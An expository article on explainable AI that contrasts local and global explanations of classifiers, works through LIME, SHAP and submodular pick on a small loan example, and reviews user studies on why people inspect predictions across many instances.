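# Understanding how a classifier reasons by inspecting its predictions on many instances

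## What the explanation of one prediction leaves out

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier, for example, may sort loan applications into approvals and refusals. Each input, such as a single application, is an instance, and the class the model assigns to it is the prediction, even when it isn't about the future. Most classifiers also output a confidence, usually the probability (between 0 and 1) that the model assigns to the class it picked. Confidence can help a user decide whether to rely on a prediction, but *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) points out that it does not directly explain how or why the model made that prediction.

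Developers usually train a modern classifier on examples with known answers rather than write its rules by hand. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. The resulting model can be very accurate but unintelligible, even to the people who built it. Research in explainable artificial intelligence tries to make such models understandable, and much of it explains one prediction at a time, such as why a model rejected a particular applicant. People who use or oversee a classifier usually also want to know how it will treat applicants they have not seen yet. An explanation of one prediction gives them limited information about this, so one approach is to inspect the classifier's predictions on many instances.

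### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for a model's prediction on one instance. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a global explanation as one that reflects the general reasoning behind a model's behaviour across a wider region of inputs, independent of any specific input.

A small loan classifier illustrates the difference. It receives three yes/no answers about each applicant: whether income is high, whether the payment record is clean (no missed payments), and whether there is a guarantor (someone who promises to repay if the applicant cannot). It approves the loan if income is high and the record is clean, or if there is a guarantor. It therefore approves five of the eight possible combinations of answers.

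| Applicant | High income | Clean record | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | approve |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | approve |
| 4 | yes | no | no | refuse |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | approve |
| 6 | no | yes | no | refuse |
| 7 | no | no | yes | approve |
| 8 | no | no | no | refuse |

If applicant 2 asks why the bank approved the application, the bank can correctly answer, "Because your income is high and you have missed no payments." If either condition were false, the classifier would reject the application, as it does for applicants 4 and 6.

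*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition that covers both global and local explanations. Let f be the classifier and T a candidate description of it from a class of readable models. L(T, f, A) measures how badly T reproduces the outputs of f on a region A of the inputs, and Ω(T) measures how complicated T is, for instance by counting its rules. T explains f on A if its error is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest error any candidate can reach on A, and Ω(T) is at most κ. Global and local explanations differ only in the choice of A. For a global explanation, A is the whole region of inputs that matters for the task. For a local explanation of an instance x*, A contains only the inputs within some distance r of x*. Since the error requirement is relative to the other candidates, a poor description can pass when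 all the candidates are poor, so it also helps to know the description's fidelity, the share of instances on which it gives the same answer as the classifier.

In the loan example, let the distance between two applications be the number of answers on which they differ. Applicants 1, 4 and 6, and applicant 2 itself, are within distance 1 of applicant 2. The rule "approve only if income is high and the record is clean" matches the classifier on all four, so it is a perfect local explanation. Over all eight applications it matches on five and fails for applicants 3, 5 and 7, who were approved because they have a guarantor. The rule "approve only if there is a guarantor" matches on all except applicant 2. A bank officer who wanted one short rule for the whole population should therefore choose the guarantor rule, but it could not explain applicant 2's approval, which prompted the inquiry.

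Scoring features instead of rules produces the same reversal. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) defines the local relevance of a set of features for an instance as the probability that a random instance with the same values on those features gets the same class. If all eight applications are equally likely, income and record together have a local relevance of 1 for applicant 2, because everyone who shares those two answers gets a loan. The guarantor answer alone has a local relevance of only 1/4, because one in four applicants without a guarantor gets a loan. Global relevance is the average of local relevance over all instances, and here the guarantor answer alone scores higher (13/16) than income and record together (5/8).

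### LIME and SHAP

Real classifiers have too many inputs for a table, so researchers compute local explanations with general-purpose methods. The most common kind of local explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature of the instance a number for its contribution to the prediction. The methods LIME and SHAP appear throughout the literature.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of the instance by randomly deleting parts of it, such as words from a text or patches from an image. It runs the classifier f on every copy and gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. Then it fits a simple model g to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by minimising L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is again the mismatch between g and f, π is the weighting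 by closeness, and Ω is the penalty for complexity. The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation.

LIME can explain applicant 2 this way, treating each "yes" as a part it can delete. Applicant 2 has two, so the only possible copies are applicants 2, 4, 6 and 8. The classifier approves applicant 2 and refuses the rest. If the four copies count equally and the sum includes a constant term, the best fit gives income and the clean record a weight of 1/2 each. No copy has a guarantor, because LIME only removes what is present. A bank that ignored guarantors would therefore produce exactly the same explanation for applicant 2, and so would a bank that refused everyone who had one. The explanation is correct but gives no information about how guarantors affect a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that an explanation can be faithful near one instance without being faithful everywhere,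 since features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. SHAP starts with the average prediction over the population, which for the loan classifier is 5/8 if all applications are equally likely and approval counts as 1. It then reveals the applicant's answers one by one and records how much each answer changes the average prediction over the cases that remain possible. These changes depend on the order in which the answers are revealed, so SHAP averages each answer's change over all orders.

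For applicant 2, learning first that there is no guarantor lowers the average from 5/8 to 1/4. Learning it second, after one of the two favourable answers, lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. Learning it last changes nothing, because approval is certain by then. Each position occurs in a third of the orders, and the mean is −5/24. The same arithmetic gives +7/24 for income and +7/24 for the clean record. The numbers add up from the average to the actual prediction: 15/24 + 7/24 + 7/24 − 5/24 = 1. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and they proved that Shapley values are the only additive attribution that satisfies it together with two other conditions. (One requires that absent features get zero. The other requires that a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.)

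*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the solution in that proof is unique only once someone has fixed how to value a partial set of features, and that this choice affects the result. In the loan example, for instance, if only one applicant in ten has a guarantor, instead of one in two, the attribution for the missing guarantor shrinks from −5/24 to −1/24, although neither the classifier nor applicant 2 has changed.

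### How much one explanation rules out

Unlike LIME's copies, SHAP's attributions account for the missing guarantor. Because this example is so small, a reader who knew that all applications were equally likely could use algebra to reconstruct the entire table from one SHAP explanation. Of the 128 possible yes/no classifiers that approve applicant 2, only one has an average of 15/24 and an attribution of −5/24 for the guarantor.

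*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies what a local explanation rules out in general. It starts with the set of all models that the reader considers possible. Seeing the prediction for one instance removes the models that disagree with it, and seeing the explanation may remove more. The paper calls the explanation informative if, on some random samples of other instances, it rules out patterns of predictions that the prediction alone left possible.

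Whether SHAP passes depends on how complicated the model might be. For decision trees, which apply a chain of checks to the features, SHAP is informative if the reader knows an upper limit on the length of the chain. Without a limit, it is completely uninformative. The proof uses the fact that, with numerical features, the SHAP values for an instance depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that instance. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite set of points that share none in tiny regions and assign them any predictions without changing the SHAP values. The loan classifier applies at most three checks, which is why its explanation is so informative.

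This result means that an explanation of the prediction for applicant 2 supports no firm conclusion about anyone else, unless the reader has other grounds for believing the classifier is simple. LIME and SHAP can still be useful, and Günther and colleagues accept local explanations as heuristics for debugging and exploring data.

### Accuracy is a separate matter

A developer might reply that the classifier's test results already cover everyone else. The standard summary of such results is a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model chose each class for instances of each true class. *Pain assessment in horses using automatic facial expression recognition* contains a typical one, which compares a neural network's predictions with classifications on the Horse Grimace Scale, a system for grading pain from a horse's face.

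| | Network: no pain | Network: pain |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: no pain | 32 | 8 |
| Scale: pain | 6 | 74 |

The network agreed with the scale in 106 of 120 cases, or 88.3%. It missed pain less often (6 of 80 cases) than it raised a false alarm (8 of 40). The four counts in the matrix don't show whether it relied on the ears, the eyes or the lighting.

This problem is named after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do sums by tapping a hoof and satisfied a commission of experts. Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was reading cues in the questioner's posture. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described a modern counterpart, an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse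 pictures carried a copyright tag. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) remarks that the classifier's high score gave no indication of the mechanism.

Testing on fresh data often fails to catch such shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the test data often contain the same accidental correlations as the training data, so the shortcut keeps working until the model is used in a new setting. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers on the X-rays. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a classifier that identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent segments of speech recordings. Similarly, if no applicant in the test data had a guarantor, the loan classifier would have the same confusion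 matrix as an otherwise identical classifier that ignored guarantors.

Two models with similar accuracy can also work differently. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, examined two classifiers that detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces, with accuracies of 99.70% and 99.17%. They generated artificial faces, altered one visual feature at a time, and kept the features whose alteration cut the model's score by more than 40%. Of these influential features, 65% were related to glasses for the first classifier, compared with 41% for the second, where the rest were incidental, such as lighting or background. The percentages are rough because a vision-language model judged which features were relevant, but the gap between them is far wider than the half-point difference in accuracy would suggest.

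Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. A LIME explanation of one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which belongs to the message header. That one explanation was enough to reveal the problem, but the researchers had to count across the dataset to learn how widespread it was. The word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

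Ma's survey lists accuracy among the global explanations because it counts anything that helps users understand a system as an explanation. That definition is too broad for studying how a classifier reasons. Accuracy compares the model's answers with the truth, whereas a global explanation has to reproduce the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

### The explanation and its reader

A global explanation is an object, such as a rule, a chart or a ranking of features. Global understanding is a person's grasp of the classifier's general behaviour, which leads to correct expectations about instances they haven't seen. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *See What I Mean?*, where understandability is a property of the explanation and understanding is a process inside the user that also depends on the user's goals and prior knowledge. Either can exist without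 the other. A clerk who has watched the loan classifier for a year may foresee its decisions without a written rule, while a new colleague may misapply the exact rule even with it on paper.

A reader's own impression is weak evidence of understanding. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), finding an explanation clear, expressing confidence or producing a correct answer is not enough to demonstrate understanding. Labarta and colleagues had 455 people work with heatmaps, which are images that colour the regions a classifier relied on. The participants' mean accuracy was 51%, while their mean confidence was 73%. Researchers therefore prefer simulation tests, in which people predict the classifier's output for a given instance. Someone who had read only the explanation for applicant 2 and applied it to everyone would predict a refusal for applicant 7, who has a low income,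 missed payments and a guarantor, but the classifier approves the loan.

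## Why users ask to see other predictions

Interview studies contain few explicit requests to see a classifier's predictions on other instances, partly because researchers usually asked people which explanations they wanted, or showed them a few designs and collected reactions. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect, but it gives a fair idea of who wants to see more than one prediction and why.

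### Requests in interviews and think-aloud sessions

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies about how they make sense of machine learning models. One of them, a user experience researcher, cared less about seeing inside a model than about being able to question it. He wanted to ask it what it would do in a given scenario, and to say "Tell me what you've done in past scenarios". This is a request for predictions on other instances, although he was speaking about models in general and not responding to an explanation he had just read.

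For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 design and user experience specialists. One of them, a practitioner at IBM, described a LIME explanation for a garment that a model predicted would not sell. The explanation gave the boot cut as the reason. She found this unsatisfying and asked, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?" The same garment with a skinny cut is another instance, so answering her question requires another prediction.

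Before the interviews, Liao and colleagues wrote a question bank, a list of questions users might ask about an AI system, divided into nine categories. Three categories cover the training data, the output and the model's performance. The other six are easier to tell apart when applied to the loan classifier.

| Category | Example | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | What is the overall logic? | All eight applicants |
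| Why | Why did applicant 2 get a loan? | The local explanation for applicant 2 |
| Why not | Why did applicant 4 not get one? | A comparison with applicant 2 |
| What if | What if applicant 2 had missed payments? | Applicant 4 |
| How to be that | What would get applicant 6 a loan? | Applicants 2 and 5 |
| How to still be this | What could change without costing applicant 2 the loan? | Applicant 1 |

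Questions in the last three categories are requests for predictions on altered applications, even though they don't mention other applicants. Questions in the "how" category are about the whole population.

The researchers put the questions on cards and asked each informant whether users had raised them. The "why" questions came up for every product and often ranked at the top. For the last three categories, informants recalled only three questions from users, although they could think of good uses for the answers. Few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, and Liao and colleagues note that people may want a kind of explanation more once they know it exists. Informants also expected "how" questions mainly from users with a background in AI or analytics, people in quality control, and people who could change the model or its data. Many of these questions were only about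 the top features, or whether the model used a particular one, rather than its overall logic. This evidence is second-hand, since the informants were designers at one company describing their users.

Think-aloud studies, in which participants voice their thoughts while they work, give more direct evidence about users. In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021), people judged the emotion in a voice clip with the help of a model's prediction and various explanations. Some made up comparison clips in their heads, for instance to "imagine what neutral sound like". In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), 8 of 11 participants preferred explanations that showed similar examples over ones that named what the model had detected, and 10 of the 11 found the examples easier to understand. The researchers suspected that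 thinking aloud had affected how people behaved. The participants were also reacting to examples they had been given, which is weaker evidence than if they had asked for them.

### What people want the other predictions for

Users' reasons for asking to see other predictions depend on what they do with the classifier. Hong and colleagues distinguish three roles. Model builders develop and test a model, model breakers (such as domain experts, product managers and auditors) check that it behaves as it should, and model consumers use its output in their own work. One person can have several of these roles.

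**Checking whether an explanation is typical.** The reasons in one explanation may apply to few other cases, as with applicant 2, and readers have more reason to wonder about this when the reasons look odd. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) describes classifiers that counted the word "problems" as evidence of a favourable product review, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-off error. The narrower "how" questions at IBM, such as whether the model uses a certain feature, are about whether that feature matters beyond one case. Model builders check this by ranking features by their importance across the data. Some of Hong and colleagues' interviewees also distrusted individual explanations. A data scientist in finance said that LIME gave him very different results from one run to the next. When results vary that much, a single explanation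 is poor evidence even about its own instance.

**Finding where the model fails.** Model builders, often with help from domain experts, assemble test cases for which they already know what the model should do. They also look for edge cases, where the model is unsure or may behave unexpectedly. Many of the practitioners said aggregate statistics were not enough to validate a model. A physician who worked on a model of patient mortality worried about "catastrophic misclassification", such as an error that leaves a critical patient in intensive care untreated. Someone has to look at individual cases to find such an error, because a single one barely changes the model's accuracy.

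Ordinary users look for failures too. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. Four had tried to fool it with non-bird sounds, including other animals and human imitations. Two had altered their own inputs, for example by clipping a recording or removing the location, and watched how the answer changed. They had done this on their own initiative, before the researchers showed them any explanations. Their behavior is better evidence than a stated preference that they wanted to see other predictions, because they had spent their own time testing the app.

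**Deciding when to rely on the model.** This reason applies mainly to model consumers. One Merlin user wanted to know "when certain identifications may be more or less reliable", and eight of the 20 asked to see the app's confidence. But a confidence value is hard to interpret for someone who hasn't seen others. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023), in *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features on How Users Scrutinize*, had 30 participants judge whether a classifier had assigned biomedical articles to the right medical topics. Each participant judged 12 articles without help and 12 with the classifier's confidence and highlights on the most influential sentences. In each set, half of the assigned topics were wrong.

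Some participants thought a confidence of 50% meant that the system was fairly confident, when it meant that the system was as unsure as possible. Another participant could see that 95% was more persuasive than 60% but did not know how to interpret a difference of one percentage point. Five said they needed time to work out how much to trust the two aids. The aids raised the average rating of how understandable the predictions were from 3.28 to 5.33 on a seven-point scale. The increase in accuracy, from 60.0% to 63.1%, was not statistically significant.

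People could learn how to interpret a classifier's confidence levels by seeing predictions at different levels alongside the correct answers. Predictions alone show what the classifier does, but a user deciding whether to rely on it also needs to know how often it is right.

Some users want to learn to recognize the category themselves. Fourteen of the Merlin users hoped that explanations would make them better at identifying birds without the app. In the article study, 16 of the 30 participants used the highlighted sentences to guide their learning. One noticed that "plasma" kept appearing in these sentences and concluded that it was a good sign of the topic hematology, a pattern that a single article could not have shown. Eighteen participants had trouble with borderline articles, which had a confidence near 50% and few highlights. Qu and colleagues therefore recommend that systems let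 users see both highly confident and borderline cases of a topic, so that they can compare the two. Participants did not request this feature, and the study did not test it.

In one of their examples, the topic "mortality" covers measures of the number of deaths in a population, but some participants wrongly accepted an article about interviews with suicide survivors because it mentioned death. A clear case of the topic next to this article might have helped them to see the difference. However, the classifier had made the same mistake, so its predictions would not reliably have shown them what the topic excludes. Ten of the 12 topic classifiers had F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.70. (The F1 score combines false alarms and misses into one number, and 1 is perfect.) People who learn a category from such a classifier will learn some of its errors. One Merlin user worried that a convincing explanation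 for a wrong identification would be "detrimental" to people trying to learn.

**Improving the model or its inputs.** Three Merlin users, all with a strong background in AI, wanted to use explanations to send corrections to the developers. Informants at IBM said that analysts and people who train models can similarly correct the data when they see what went wrong. Model builders also compare successive versions of a model, and one told Hong and colleagues that his team generally keeps the dataset the same for these comparisons. Other users can change only what they give the model. Four Merlin users wanted to learn how to take better photos or recordings for the app, and an IBM designer spoke of clinicians who would adapt their note-taking to suit a system that extracts information from their notes. For these users, two predictions on the same input, before and after they change it, are more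 useful than a broad sample of other people's inputs.

### Users who want less

Many people have no use for the global view. A designer whom Liao and colleagues interviewed could not imagine a doctor thinking "I'm so busy, let me read more about this AI", though the designer did expect doctors to want some confirmation of how the AI makes decisions. This was a guess, not an observed refusal. Another informant had firmer grounds. Doctors had made it very clear that a tool must not interrupt their workflow, and every added explanation made it less seamless.

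Other people ask about one case. In interviews by Hong and colleagues, the head of AI at a bank said that representatives who must tell a customer about a refused loan need a justification for that refusal, preferably one that suggests how to turn it into an approval. A few altered versions of the customer's own application could help, but the bank's decisions about other customers would add little.

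In the Merlin interviews, Kim and colleagues gave participants a survey based on the IBM question bank. For every question, most or all of them said that they knew the answer or were curious about it. The researchers then asked participants how much effort they would make to find out. One said, "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way", and nine others expressed similar views. Another preferred to leave the app a black box: "I don't want to ruin the mystique." The exceptions were three people who worked with AI and three keen birders. One of the AI group wanted to "get some data and play with it myself", and the birders were curious about hard cases such as mockingbirds, which imitate other species. A questionnaire that measures only curiosity will therefore overstate how many people would study a set of predictions.

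Showing more instances may also disappoint the people who do look at them. Kim and colleagues tested a design that showed users training photos that the model supposedly found similar to their own. Participants understood it at once, but many called it uninformative because it did not show which features of the birds had mattered. Fourteen of the 20 participants chose as a favourite a design that matched parts of their photo, such as a wing or a beak, to parts of other photos.

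Users' interest in the model also depends on the task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that researchers piloted in think-aloud sessions with five people. The first three had to say whether a claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI's decisions and explanations. The researchers then asked the next two whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and these participants paid more attention to the AI. Five people are too few to establish much, but the result makes sense because people who can settle a case from the evidence have little reason to study the classifier.

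### Liking the global view and understanding it

*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compares local and global explanations. It analyses responses from 49 people, recruited online, who read about patients a decision tree had placed at high risk of coronary heart disease. The local explanation gave the conditions that led to the patient's result. The global explanation listed every rule the tree uses to predict high risk, then stated which one applied to the patient.

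Participants rated several statements, including "I understand how the model would behave for another patient". They also ticked the features they thought were important, and the researchers calculated an error score from the mismatches between those features and the ones in the explanation. All scores below run from 0 to 1.

| | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
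| Says they understand how the model would treat another patient | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Finds the explanation too long | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Error in choosing the features | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

On average, people felt they understood global and local explanations about equally well, although they found the global ones wordier and made more errors after reading them. When the researchers grouped participants by their answers, 16 strongly preferred global explanations, 22 leaned slightly towards them, and 11 strongly preferred local ones. All three groups made more errors with global explanations. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that a considerable number of people preferred the longer explanations even when they did not fully understand them.

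However, the scoring exaggerates this gap. The correct answer after a local explanation was the set of features that had led to the patient's own result, while after a global one it was every feature in the tree. Under the same scheme, a reader who said that income and payment record were important for applicant 2 would get a perfect score after a local explanation but make one error in three after a global one, because the guarantor appears in another rule. Participants had begun each task by considering which features might influence a particular patient's risk, so some of them may have been right about the patient and still lost marks. The study also asked only whether they felt they understood how the model would treat another patient, and never had them predict the result. It is good evidence that many people like global explanations, but much weaker evidence that they understand them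 less well than local ones.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a larger experiment that also relied on self-ratings. The researchers showed 128 people seven charts that explained a model, four local and three global. Participants saw every chart once on its own and once with an explanatory text written by a language model, and each time rated the statement "I understand how the model works" on a five-point scale. The text raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96. The gain was 0.36 points for local charts and 0.32 for global ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). Because this compares only how much the text helped, it does not show that people understood local and global charts equally well.

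The ratings for the individual charts, averaged over both conditions, address that question more directly. The mean was 3.87 for the local charts and 3.67 for the global ones. Almost all of the gap comes from one global chart, a SHAP beeswarm plot, which shows the feature attributions for an entire dataset at once. It received the lowest rating of the seven charts (3.32), and without it the global mean would be 3.85. Because each chart also concerned a different task, the experiment can't establish whether people struggled with the number of instances, the design of the plot or its subject, quality control in manufacturing.

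## Choosing which instances to look at

A classifier may make thousands of predictions a day, but a person trying to learn how it reasons can study only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues call the number of explanations a person is willing to look at the budget, B, and the selection of B instances the pick step. Each way of picking instances makes some of the classifier's behaviour easy to see but misses other behaviour.

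### Sampling by outcome and by confidence

In a random sample, every instance is equally likely to be selected, so the sample shows the classifier's behaviour in roughly its usual proportions. But a small sample will often miss rare behaviour. For example, the network for detecting pain in horses' faces raised 8 false alarms and missed pain 6 times in 120 cases. A random sample of 12 of these cases would contain one or two errors on average, and more than half of such samples would contain no cases of missed pain.

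A reader can make sure of seeing each kind of error by taking equal numbers of cases from the four cells of the confusion matrix. For the horses, these are true positives (pain the network detected), true negatives (no pain, and none detected), false positives (pain detected where there was none) and false negatives (pain the network missed). Taking three from each cell also gives 12 cases, but half of them are errors, although the network errs in fewer than 12% of all cases. A reader who forgets how the sample was chosen will think the network is much worse than it is. Each true positive in the sample represents about 25 cases, while each false negative represents only two. This method also requires the correct answers, which are sometimes impossible to get. For example, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

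Developers looking for faults may prefer to see only errors. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its later predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Only these two errors could reveal that it was detecting snow, because the other eight photos followed the same pattern as the training photos. Even so, just 12 of the 27 students mentioned snow as a possible feature. After they saw explanations for the same ten predictions, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

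Someone who looks only at errors will tend to miss shortcuts that produce correct answers. For example, the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". On data like its training posts, this shortcut would usually give the right answer, so it would seldom appear among the errors.

Readers can also sort instances by the classifier's confidence. Confident cases tend to show its clearest patterns, but they may contain so much evidence for one class that it is hard to tell which parts mattered. The loan classifier gives no confidence values, but applicant 1 presents a similar problem. This applicant has a high income, a clean record and a guarantor, and would still get the loan if any one of these changed, so the approval shows little about which conditions the bank requires. Applicant 2, who has no guarantor, is more informative because changing either the income or the record would lead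 to a refusal.

Borderline cases, where the classifier is unsure, are useful because small changes to them can alter the prediction, which helps show where one class ends and another begins. But they are often unusual, so someone who sees only borderline cases may not learn what a typical member of either class looks like. Confident errors are worth inspecting separately because a user who relies on the confidence value gets no warning of them.

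### Whether borderline and misclassified cases help

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested whether such cases help people predict a classifier's outputs. Of the 46 participants, all with experience in machine learning or data science, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. The classifier used five features to sort Boston homes by price into low, medium and high. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about things like crime rates instead of reading the explanations.

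Participants first studied three explained homes, one from each price class, and then predicted which class the classifier would assign to two more homes, both of which it had misclassified. They later answered the same questions about those two homes with the help of explained cases near the boundary between classes. These cases included misclassified homes and counterfactual samples, which resemble another instance but receive a different prediction.

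| Correct guesses of the classifier's prediction | Before | With the added cases |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20 of 48 (42%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| SHAP | 15 of 44 (34%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |

The researchers also gave each person an overall score, based partly on questions about the effects of individual features. This score rose in both groups, and the increases were significant after adjusting for differences between participants. Without the adjustment, the increase for SHAP narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

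Some of the improvement may have come from practice rather than the added cases, because everyone did the tasks in the same order. Jalali and colleagues had noticed in an earlier task that participants were getting used to the charts. No group received extra typical cases instead, so it is hard to separate the effect of seeing borderline cases from the effect of seeing more cases. Since the classifier had misclassified both test homes, the study can't show whether the added cases would help people with its ordinary, correct predictions.

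Borderline cases can also be harder to understand. In the earlier task, participants answered questions about how features affected the classifier's predictions for two homes, both correctly placed in the low-price class. The SHAP group's mean score fell from 8.18 for the more confident prediction to 5.55 for the less confident one, while the LIME group's score did not change significantly. The SHAP group's score fell partly because the scale of the charts varied, so features with tiny contributions could still have long bars. Jalali and colleagues recommend that explanations use fixed scales and include counterfactual samples and both correctly classified and misclassified cases near the boundary.

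Clear, typical examples of a class can be useful, as well as cases near the boundary. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) presents a method of choosing examples for people who don't know the subject, such as users of a classifier that recognises unfamiliar scripts. It cites earlier evidence that cases near a boundary often give more insight than the cases most similar to the one in question. But its method also favours clear, representative examples of each class, since non-experts may not know what a normal member looks like.

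### Submodular pick

Choosing instances at random, or by outcome or confidence, doesn't take the content of their explanations into account, so a reader may end up with ten explanations that all list the same two features. Submodular pick, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with LIME, is designed to avoid this repetition.

The method first runs LIME on every instance in a set and puts the results in a matrix W, with a row for each instance and a column for each feature. The entry W_ij is the absolute value of the weight that feature j has in the explanation of instance i, or zero if the feature does not appear there. The importance of feature j is the square root of its column total:

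I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|)

A feature that appears in many explanations therefore has a high importance, although the square root reduces the advantage: four times the total weight gives only twice the importance. The coverage of a set of instances V is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of its explanations. Each feature counts once, however many of the chosen explanations include it:

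c(V) = Σ_j I_j, summed over features j with W_ij > 0 for some instance i in V

The aim is to find the set of at most B instances with the highest coverage. Suppose there are four instances, A to D, and every weight is either 0 or 1.

| Instance | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
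| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a budget of two instances, submodular pick first takes the one that adds the most coverage. A and B would each add 3.15, C 2.73 and D 2.00. A and B tie, so it takes A, which comes first in the list. B would now add nothing, because A already covers features 1 and 2. C would add only feature 3, worth 1.00, while D would still add 2.00. Submodular pick therefore takes D and stops, with a coverage of 5.15 out of a possible 6.15. Because C is left out, the reader doesn't learn that the classifier uses feature 3.

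This procedure is greedy, meaning it makes the best choice at each step without looking ahead. A and D are the best possible pair here, but a greedy procedure can miss the best pair. Suppose three explanations contain features {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. The third has the highest coverage on its own (5.66), so the procedure picks it first, and adding either of the others brings the total to 6.66. The first two together would have covered all six features, for a total of 7.66.

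Searching for the best set directly is impractical when there are many instances, because the number of possible sets grows very quickly. However, coverage is submodular, which means that an instance never adds more to a set than it would to a subset of that set. For example, C would have added 2.73 at the start but only 1.00 after A. This limits how far the greedy method can fall short of the best coverage.

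To see why, let c* be the coverage of the best set of B instances. At any step, adding every member of that set would raise the current coverage to at least c*. Because coverage is submodular, the members' separate gains add up to at least the gap between the current coverage and c*, so at least one member would close 1/B of the gap or more. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After B steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B c*, which is always less than c*/e, or about 37% of c*. The greedy method therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage.

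Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. The participants compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" with one trained on the same data after many of the accidental clues had been removed. The original classifier scored higher on the newsgroup test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a new collection of web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Participants looked at explanations of six posts, with six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. Each way of choosing and explaining the posts had 100 participants. Those who saw posts chosen by submodular pick chose the better classifier much more often than those who saw a random selection.

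In a second experiment, participants looked at ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The researchers then retrained it without those words and repeated the process with new participants, for three rounds. Participants removed more words with submodular pick than with random selection (200 on average, compared with 157), and submodular pick also produced more accurate classifiers on the web pages.

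People do well on both tasks by noticing suspicious features, which submodular pick is designed to reveal. It is less suited to showing how the classifier uses a feature. Because it ignores the sign of the weights, a word that supports a class in one review and counts against it in another is treated as covered once either review is picked, even if its weight there is tiny. The method also ignores whether predictions are correct, so it may leave out every error. Later work on ExSum, a framework for scoring general statements about a classifier, found that conclusions drawn from instances chosen this way can mislead. Images pose a further problem because a patch in one photo has no obvious counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as colour, but left this for future work.

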